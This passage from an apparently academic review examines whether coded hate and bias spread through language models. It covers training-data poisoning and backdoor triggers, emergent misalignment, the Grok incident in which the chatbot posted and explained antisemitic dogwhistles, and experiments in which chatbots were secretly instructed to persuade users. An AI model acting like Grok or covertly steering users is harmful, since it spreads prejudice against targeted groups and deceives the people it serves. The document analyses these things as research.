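The experiment does not show that this happened. The numbers came from several unrelated subcultures, and a preference for 420 is not evidence of a view about Jews. To find out whether the hateful code mattered, researchers would need to compare models trained on datasets that differ only in whether they include it, and ask those models about the groups it targets. The codes were also very common in the data, whereas in a web corpus they would be far outnumbered by ordinary dates, prices and telephone numbers.

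Researchers still disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three explanations. Training may strengthen a harmful persona already present in the model, the model may pick up the intent or context its examples imply, or the effect may come from the training process itself. Under the first two, coded language could plausibly cause wider harm. But Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found evidence against the persona explanation. They measured how far test questions were from the training data in the original model's internal numbers, and the trained model's answers tended to be more harmful when the distance was smaller, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. This fits the number experiment, where the damage was confined to formats close to that of the examples.

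The data also entered training later than web text does. Betley's team took models that companies had already pretrained and trained them further on a much smaller dataset (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Someone who publishes hateful numbers on a website cannot control what a model learns last in this way.

### What Grok read on X

A chatbot can also pick up bias from text it reads while answering. Training changes a model's parameters and can affect every later conversation. Text in a prompt affects only the answers the software supplies it for, but it needs no training run and can work within seconds of publication.

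On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, published a series of antisemitic posts. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes some of them. In one, Grok replied to a post about a user called Cindy Steinberg with "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." PolitiFact identifies the phrase as an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. It also reports that a troll account had used the name Steinberg to post that children who died in the Texas floods were "future fascists".

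According to CBS News, when users asked what the remark about the surname meant, Grok responded that it referred to "the pattern-noticing meme" and that people with names like Steinberg kept turning up in left-wing activism. The Blue Square Alliance, which campaigns against antisemitism, lists both "every damn time" and "the noticing" among the dogwhistles Grok used that day.

Grok used the coded phrase "every damn time" in public and explained its hidden meaning when asked. Tests of decoding do not measure whether a model will do both. A human speaker would normally keep the phrase's meaning deniable. Grok also praised Hitler openly.

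xAI blamed a software update, not the model's training. In a statement that iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces, the company said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". For 16 hours, old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. xAI said it had removed the code and reorganised the system.

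If this is right, other users' posts steered Grok much as a few conspiratorial questions and answers steered GPT-3 in McGuffie and Newhouse's experiment. But the statement comes from the company responsible, and it does not show where Grok got the meme. Grok may have read the phrase in the posts, or it may have learned it in training, with the posts only making it more likely to appear. A person quoted by PolitiFact puts more weight on the developer's choices, saying that if you "turn the dial for politically incorrect", such posts will follow. xAI could test these explanations by running the same model on the same questions without the extremist posts, and then without the instructions.

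Microsoft's chatbot Tay had a similar problem in 2016. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) says Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours because trolls had got it to post offensive tweets. In both cases, users influenced the chatbot directly rather than by planting hateful pages in a pretraining dataset.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites linked to the Kremlin. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33 per cent of their answers. NewsGuard saw this as a sign of "LLM grooming", or flooding the web with falsehoods so that they enter training data or the search results that chatbots read.

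In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) pointed instead to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published so little that a search turns up mostly poor ones. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, repeating each question in four separate sessions per city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Only four cited a Pravda site in support of a false claim.

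Almost all the citations came in response to questions about obscure claims that closely matched Pravda stories. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across a wider range of questions. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring method, for using obscure questions designed to get past safeguards, and for counting some answers that had identified a claim as disinformation.

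These are good reasons to distrust the 33 per cent figure. The argument against grooming is weaker, because a gap in reliable information may explain why a planted story works without showing that nobody planted it. The person who invents a story is often its only source, so deliberate planting would also have its greatest effect on obscure claims. Lawfare describes how false stories can fill these data voids by spreading through fringe outlets, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) links grooming to the deliberate targeting of such gaps. Alyukov and colleagues themselves accept that people can create data voids artificially.

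The 5 per cent figure also rests on only 13 questions asked on one day. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the answers that supported false claims, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. This suggests that most of the false answers did not come from Pravda pages found during a search, though a chatbot can use a page without citing it. They could have come from training data or guesswork. Because all four chatbots could search the web, the test cannot separate the effects of training data from those of search results.

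More reliable coverage may reduce the problem. In an informal check published in November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false claims NewsGuard had identified and linked to fact-checkers. Two claims are too few to show a trend, but the check illustrates that when bias enters through search, a new page can correct it without anyone retraining the model.

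The same problem could arise with coded hate. If a user asked a chatbot about a code that extremists coined last week, its search might find only their pages, and it might repeat their innocent cover story as a definition. Nobody in the Pravda dispute tested this, and the Pravda network's false stories about Ukraine are mostly open claims, not dogwhistles.

### Planting hate through the open web

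None of these experiments tested whether coded hate planted in pretraining data affects a finished chatbot. Souly and colleagues' results make it plausible that planted text could teach a model, or at least a base model, to give a hateful response to a rare trigger phrase. Most users would never type the phrase, so such a backdoor would do little to spread prejudice unless somebody also circulated it.

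Making a major English-language model generally more hateful would be much harder. Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that Dolma already holds hundreds of thousands of extremist or hateful documents, so another 250 would increase that number by less than 1 per cent. In Li, Chen and colleagues' experiment, 4chan posts made a small model noticeably more toxic, but they were 10 per cent of its training text, more than 60,000 times the planted share in Souly and colleagues' largest model. Li, Chen and colleagues did not test very small amounts, so a lower share might have worked, but probably not one as small as Souly and colleagues used.

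Deliberate seeding therefore seems most plausible for new codes, for languages with little text online and for chatbots that read recent posts or search results. The evidence from real use is currently strongest for these chatbots. Grok's posts reached a large audience after a fault that lasted 16 hours, and according to xAI, nobody had poisoned Grok's training data.

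## Whether biased model output influences readers as coded human speech does

Experiments on voters suggest that a coded phrase mainly makes people rely more on their existing views of a group when they choose a candidate or policy, and does little to change those views. Most experiments on model output instead measure whether people's opinions move towards the side the output favours, so the two sets of results are hard to compare directly.

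### How a code brings existing attitudes to bear

The political scientist Tali Mendelberg set out the best-known theory of coded racial messages in *The Race Card* (2001) and defended it in *Racial Priming Revived* (2008). Mendelberg argues that since the 1960s most white Americans have accepted a norm of racial equality and have not wanted to think of themselves as racist. Many still hold what psychologists call racial resentment, which includes the belief that Black people would be as well off as white people if they tried harder.

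An explicit message makes a hostile claim using words such as "blacks". Listeners notice that it breaks the "norm of racial equality" and reject it. An implicit message conveys much the same thing through a picture or a phrase such as "inner city", and listeners who don't notice the racial content let their resentment influence their choice. The theory therefore predicts that an implicit message will have much less influence once somebody points out that it is about race. Saul calls these implicit messages covert dogwhistles, but thinks "norm of racial equality" is too generous a name. The norm rules out slurs and claims of genetic inferiority, but many people who accept it still blame Black poverty on Black culture.

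Researchers call the effect racial priming and measure it as an interaction:

S = a + bR + cM + d(R × M)

S is a person's support for a policy, R is that person's racial resentment relative to the average, and M is 1 for people who received the coded message and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient c is the average change in support, and d is the priming effect, which is how much more a person's resentment matters among people who received the message.

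Suppose that half of all voters are resentful, and that 50 per cent of each half want more prisons. If a coded message raises support to 65 per cent among the resentful and lowers it to 35 per cent among the others, average support stays at 50 per cent. An experiment that measured only the average would miss the effect.

Some of Mendelberg's evidence comes from the 1988 presidential election. The Democrat, Michael Dukakis, led the polls until George H. W. Bush began talking about Willie Horton in June. Torices notes that Bush's lead was largest in October, when his campaign focused on Horton. Late in the campaign, Jesse Jackson called the Horton advertisement racist, and Dukakis recovered somewhat, but not enough to win.

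As Saul points out, polls like these cannot show that race had anything to do with the change. A survey of 900 white Americans is more informative. Mendelberg used the date of each interview to estimate how much each person had heard about Horton. Greater exposure did not make people more resentful, but it made resentful people more likely to favour Bush. The link weakened after Jackson's criticism. Nobody was assigned to see the advertisement, so other events in the same weeks may have contributed.

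Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley published a cleaner test in 2005. Interviewers telephoned a random national sample and asked 290 white adults whether they would rather spend money on new prisons for "violent criminals" or on antipoverty programmes to prevent crime. Half of them, chosen at random, heard "violent inner city criminals" instead.

Among people who heard the plain version, racial attitudes were unrelated to the answer. Among those who heard "inner city", people with negative stereotypes of Black Americans were more likely to choose prisons, and people without them were less likely. According to Mendelberg, racial attitudes predicted the answers in this second group better than party, ideology, education or fear of crime did. Each half of the sample had only about 145 people, which is small for this kind of comparison. Saul suggests that the less prejudiced respondents may have recognised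 "inner city" as a euphemism and reacted against it, in which case the phrase was not covert for them.

Even blander words can have this effect. In 2000, Valentino, Hutchings and White showed people versions of a campaign advertisement that attacked "wasteful government spending". Racial resentment had little influence on which candidate people chose if they saw no political advertisement, but it had more if they saw the attack on spending, even when the pictures showed only things like medical files and the Statue of Liberty. The influence was greatest when the pictures showed Black people benefiting from the spending, and it disappeared when pictures of Black families accompanied the advertisement's praise for hard-working Americans.

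### The dispute over racial priming

The largest experiments of that period did not support the theory. Huber and Lapinski (2006), in *The "Race Card" Revisited*, tested over 6,300 people in two randomised experiments. Some participants saw an implicit appeal, an advertisement against welfare with a picture of a Black woman. Others saw an explicit version, which also said that Black recipients especially took advantage of taxpayers. Participants tended to reject the explicit version, as Mendelberg would expect, but the implicit version did not increase the effect of racial resentment on their opinions any more than the explicit one did. Huber and Lapinski suggest that education affects both how readily people draw on racial attitudes and whether they accept a message, so each of Mendelberg's assumptions may hold only for a different group of people.

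Mendelberg replied that many participants probably never saw an advertisement. In an earlier study that used the same internet television system, technical faults kept at least 62 per cent of participants from receiving one. If the same share missed the advertisements in this study and the analysis counted them as viewers, the measured effect would be about 38 per cent of its true size.

That would be a serious problem, but it may not fully explain the result. With the effect diluted to that extent, 6,300 people provide roughly as much statistical information as 900 people who all saw the advertisement (6,300 × 0.38²). Mendelberg's own experiment in Michigan had 251 participants.

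Huber and Lapinski also asked about racial attitudes just before showing the advertisement. Mendelberg thinks these questions made everyone think about race and so hid the difference between the versions. This is plausible, but Hurwitz and Peffley still found an effect, although their interviewers, by Saul's account, also asked about racial attitudes before the question on prisons. The interval between the questions may have been longer in their survey.

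Mendelberg also argues that 17 studies, with over 5,000 participants in total, had found effects of racial cues. The list includes only studies that found such effects, so it cannot show how many studies found none. Nine of the 17 had fewer than 290 participants, and researchers often don't publish small studies that find no effect. Most of the 17 also compared an implicit cue with no cue or a different picture, so they support the claim that coded messages make people rely more on their racial attitudes, but not the further claim that explicit messages fail to do so.

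The exchange ended without agreement. Huber and Lapinski answered that Mendelberg's objections were unfounded and that the evidence against the theory was far stronger than the evidence for it. In the rejoinder *Racial priming*, Mendelberg wrote that they now claimed to have found priming in one subgroup, and continued to blame their other results on their research design.

The claim about explicit messages has since become harder to defend. In 2018, Nicholas Valentino, Fabian Neuner and Matthew Vandenbroek reported that voters no longer rejected explicit racial appeals, as the theory predicts they would. Saul had expected voters to reject a racial dogwhistle they recognised, but wrote in the same year that this no longer seemed certain after Trump. If the norm against explicit racial appeals has weakened, a politician gains less from using a code. The code still offers deniability, and it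 may still cause racial attitudes to influence how people answer a question they would otherwise answer without thinking about race.

The evidence on religious codes is simpler because the in-group is supposed to notice them. Torices summarises a 2015 study by Bethany Albertson on phrases such as "wonder-working power". Both open and coded religious appeals persuaded listeners who shared the speaker's faith. Open appeals did not persuade other listeners, while coded ones persuaded them about as well as the same speech with no religious reference. The code therefore appealed to one audience without putting off the other, which is the benefit that McCready's model describes.

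### Writing and judging with a biased system

The first experiment on model output used a writing assistant. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The model had hidden instructions to argue either that social media was good for society or that it was bad.

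People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue the assistant's side in any given sentence. Convenience explains some of this, but participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words. Their answers in a later survey also shifted towards the assistant's view. Among people whose assistant favoured social media, 45 per cent said it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. The shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation whether the assistant favoured or opposed social media, which is small by the usual convention.

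Few participants noticed the slant. Of those whose views the assistant supported, 10 per cent found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those whose views it opposed. Participants took the survey soon after writing, so the experiment did not measure how long the shift lasted.

A follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found a similar shift in 2,582 people who wrote about societal issues, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026). An earlier version, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, adds that most participants were unaware of what was happening. Warning people about the assistant's bias did not reduce the shift. Mendelberg's theory suggests that warnings should help, but her argument is about race, where people have a norm to protect,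 and having a view about social media violates no such norm.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether people learn a bias from a machine and keep it when they judge for themselves. Fifty people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image classifier trained on their 5,000 answers answered "sad" 65 per cent of the time. The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on almost perfectly accurate labels with the same 3-point bias, its bias stayed at 3 points.

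New participants then judged more faces, saw the classifier's answer after each judgement, and could change their own. Their first answer for each face, given before they saw the classifier's, grew more biased, from 50 per cent "sad" at the start to 61 per cent in the final block. Other groups saw answers from people instead, and some participants received false information about the source. The table shows the average rise in the share of "sad" answers above its starting level.

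| Source of the answers | Participants thought it was AI | Participants thought it was a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The classifier | 6.4 points | 3.9 points |
| Other people | 2.5 points | 0.9 points (not significant) |

The classifier's answers were more biased than the people's, so participants had more bias to learn from them. Participants also gave more weight to answers they believed came from AI. When an answer disagreed with theirs, they switched about 32 per cent of the time if they thought it came from AI, regardless of its actual source, compared with 11 to 17 per cent if they thought it came from a person. People may reasonably expect a machine to be better at snap judgements about faces, and they might not trust one as much on politics or race.

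Glickman and Sharot also tested a social stereotype. They showed 100 people photographs of six people of different races and genders and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants chose the white man 32 per cent of the time. They then looked at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 per cent of which showed white men. Afterwards, they chose the white man 38 per cent of the time. The choices of a control group that looked at abstract patterns did not change. Each picture appeared for only 1.5 seconds, so brief exposure to a model's stereotype can affect people's judgement, at least for a few minutes.

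*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of stereotypes in model-written text. Across four experiments, 782 people looked at photographs of strangers and chose words to describe their characters. At first they chose alone, and they already tended to give men words associated with men and women words associated with women. In the next round they received recommendations. These were single words in two of the experiments, and in the other two they were short descriptions that GPT-3.5 wrote from words the researchers supplied.

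Recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped, and recommendations that went against the stereotypes reversed the original bias. In the second of the two experiments with single words, people took on 46 per cent of the bias in stereotyped recommendations but only 29 per cent of the bias in the opposite ones. Descriptions written by GPT-3.5 were better than single words at spreading views that went against the stereotypes, perhaps because they gave readers a fuller picture of the person.

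These results are only modest evidence that biased text changes readers' beliefs. Allan and colleagues measured people's choices while the advice was on the screen and did not test them again without it. Participants may have followed the advice only because its source seemed to know something about the strangers.

Advice can affect what people do even if it doesn't change their beliefs. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe experiments in which people chose between job applicants with a model's help. When the model was moderately biased, participants copied its racial preferences almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. They resisted only when the bias was extreme. The model seems to have kept its influence when its bias was subtle, much as a covert dogwhistle does, although it gave recommendations rather than coded messages.

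### Covert and open argument by a chatbot

All of these experiments showed people biased output and then measured its effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, also tested how often such output reaches people in ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, they instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other groups used the chatbot without this instruction. At the end, some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

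| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| Typical length of the argument | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

The covert effect is close to the limit of what the experiment could detect, and the 1-point shift in support could be chance. The effect was weak partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to give the chatbot more chances to raise it. This does not fully explain the weak effect, because the estimate was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who did receive the argument, and those whose habits gave the chatbot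 more chances were no more persuaded.

Timing probably accounts for some of the difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the covert mentions were days or weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to make a covert mention in the 24 hours before that survey, the covert effect was about 0.10. Who was in this subgroup depended on how people behaved during the experiment, so the figure is only suggestive.

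The same project included a smaller test during the four weeks of preparation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. This is close to what Jakesch and colleagues found with a writing assistant. A slanted model can therefore shift opinion somewhat without users being told that it is meant to persuade them, provided that they spend some time on the topic.

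Velez and colleagues found open persuasion about ten times as effective as covert persuasion. This does not necessarily contradict Mendelberg's theory that implicit messages work better than explicit ones, because the experiments hid different things. The covert chatbot argued plainly for or against a policy and hid only that it had been instructed to do so, whereas a dogwhistle draws on a prejudice without arguing for it. Arguing openly for basic income also breaks no social norm, so listeners had no reason to reject the argument immediately. The experiment is good evidence that a few passing remarks from a chatbot change few minds, but it did not test whether they can make an existing prejudice matter more.

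Chatbots can also be quite persuasive when they argue openly about politics. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven recent models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive.

The same ability can reduce prejudice. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes an experiment with 1,224 American adults who believed at least one of six such theories. Each participant wrote down the belief and their evidence for it. One group then discussed the belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to debunk it. A second group talked with the same model about working from home, and a third only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

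The debunking conversation substantially reduced belief compared with the other conditions. It also improved attitudes towards Jews among participants who had started with unfavourable ones, even though it focused on facts and included no appeal to be less prejudiced. Labelling the belief as dangerous was less effective than giving reasons against it. The Horton case was different because Jackson's criticism reminded voters of a norm they already accepted, whereas someone who openly believes a conspiracy theory about Jews may not accept such a norm.

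### How people and models learn and pass on associations

People and language models seem to acquire coded associations in similar ways. Mendelberg traces the racial meaning of "inner city" to its frequent pairing with run-down, mostly Black neighbourhoods, and a model could learn the link from the same pairings. Saul gives a similar history for "government spending". In the 1980s, Republican politicians worked to associate it with racial minorities, and news reports about public assistance greatly overrepresented Black recipients.

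Such pairings may also shift national opinion. Martin Gilens, whose work Mendelberg summarises, found that white Americans turned against generous welfare in the 1960s and 1970s as the media increasingly pictured the poor as Black and undeserving. Opposition fell in the 1980s, when coverage showed more white people in poverty. The worsening economy could also have made people more sympathetic in those years, although Gilens tried to rule out other explanations.

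People also fill gaps in their memory with familiar associations, much as a model predicts a likely continuation. In the largest study on Mendelberg's list, Franklin Gilliam and Shanto Iyengar showed some participants a television crime report with no picture of a suspect. Nearly half of these participants later remembered seeing a Black suspect.

People also repeat coded phrases without meaning to. David Domke gave 160 evening students a news article, and some of them received a version that included phrases such as "gangs", "inner city" and "crack cocaine". When Domke asked for their thoughts about crime, 34 per cent of the students who had read those phrases used them or related ones, more than double the share among the others. Probably neither the students nor most of the reporters who replayed the Horton advertisement intended a racial message. A model that learns "inner city" from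 campaign speeches and uses it in a new speech passes the phrase on in much the same way, whether or not its output counts as a dogwhistle.

The similarity is weaker for resisting a message. People often consider what a message means for their own group. Ismail White's *When race matters and when it doesn't* (2007) concludes that racial cues work differently on Black and white Americans. Mendelberg describes one of its experiments, in which participants read about a politician who wanted more money for food stamps. White participants drew on their racial attitudes only when the article mentioned "inner city families", not when it named Black and Hispanic people. Black participants responded more to the article that named them. But they also reacted badly to "inner city", so belonging to the targeted group did not fully protect them from the stigma.

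People may also suppress a prejudice when they notice it. Nayda Terkildsen showed 409 people from a Kentucky jury pool a story about an invented candidate for governor, with a photograph of a white man, a light-skinned Black man or a dark-skinned Black man. Among participants who cared about how others saw them, racial attitudes affected ratings of the light-skinned candidate but not the dark-skinned one. The darker photograph seems to have made race obvious enough for them to correct themselves.

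Post-trained models can appear to do the same, since some describe a group favourably when a prompt names it but judge its dialect harshly. Marin-Llobet and colleagues liken this to the split between people's stated and implicit attitudes, but the causes are probably different. Terkildsen's participants held a norm and applied it when they noticed it was relevant, whereas a model's good behaviour depends on how far its training generalises. Pointing out a cue in the prompt can also backfire, as it sometimes did when Kondapally and colleagues labelled the dialect of each tweet.

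Readers can also reject a biased model's message, which limits its influence. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, people with the covertly persuasive chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, even though it was instructed to be discreet. A company whose chatbot pushed users harder would risk losing them. But readers can only reject bias they notice, and they may not recognize a phrase such as "inner city" as an attempt at persuasion.

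### Dogwhistles written by a model

No published study appears to have tested how dogwhistles written by a model affect readers. Researchers such as Mendelsohn and colleagues have tested whether models recognise and explain dogwhistles, while the experiments on readers used open arguments, ordinary stereotypes or pictures. We can therefore only infer whether model-written dogwhistles affect people as human ones do, and the answer probably depends on the type of dogwhistle.

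Covert codes seem likely to work regardless of who wrote them. Hurwitz and Peffley's respondents heard "inner city" in an interviewer's survey question, not in a politician's speech, and did not need to believe that the speaker was hostile. If the phrase has an effect because of what listeners already associate with it, it could have the same effect in a chatbot's summary of a crime report.

Overt codes that signal the speaker's identity should lose much of their force when a chatbot uses them. "Wonder-working power" can win a politician evangelical votes, but a chatbot has no faith to share and is not running for office. The codes may keep their force if a person publishes the model's text under their own name, because readers will then draw conclusions about that person. Codes that name a target, such as "Skype" for a slur, should lose some force, but less than codes that signal identity.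 An in-group reader can decode them without trusting the author, and may enjoy seeing a chatbot use them, as some of Grok's audience perhaps did.

Coded language could influence readers less or more if they know a model wrote it. They might be more alert to bias in a chatbot's answer. But they might also assume that a machine has no political motive. Glickman and Sharot's participants gave more weight to answers they believed came from AI, and most of Jakesch and colleagues' participants considered the assistant knowledgeable, even when it disagreed with them.

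Researchers could test this by adapting the "inner city" experiment. They would measure participants' racial attitudes several weeks in advance, to avoid the problem that Mendelberg saw in Huber and Lapinski's design. Participants would then read a short model-written article about crime, with or without the phrase, and say whether they would rather spend money on prisons or on antipoverty programmes. The researchers would tell some participants that a chatbot wrote the article and others that a journalist or a politician did, and would point out the phrase's racial meaning to a random half of each group. They would then check whether the phrase changed how strongly racial attitudes predict the answers, because average support for prisons could stay the same even if the phrase had influenced readers.
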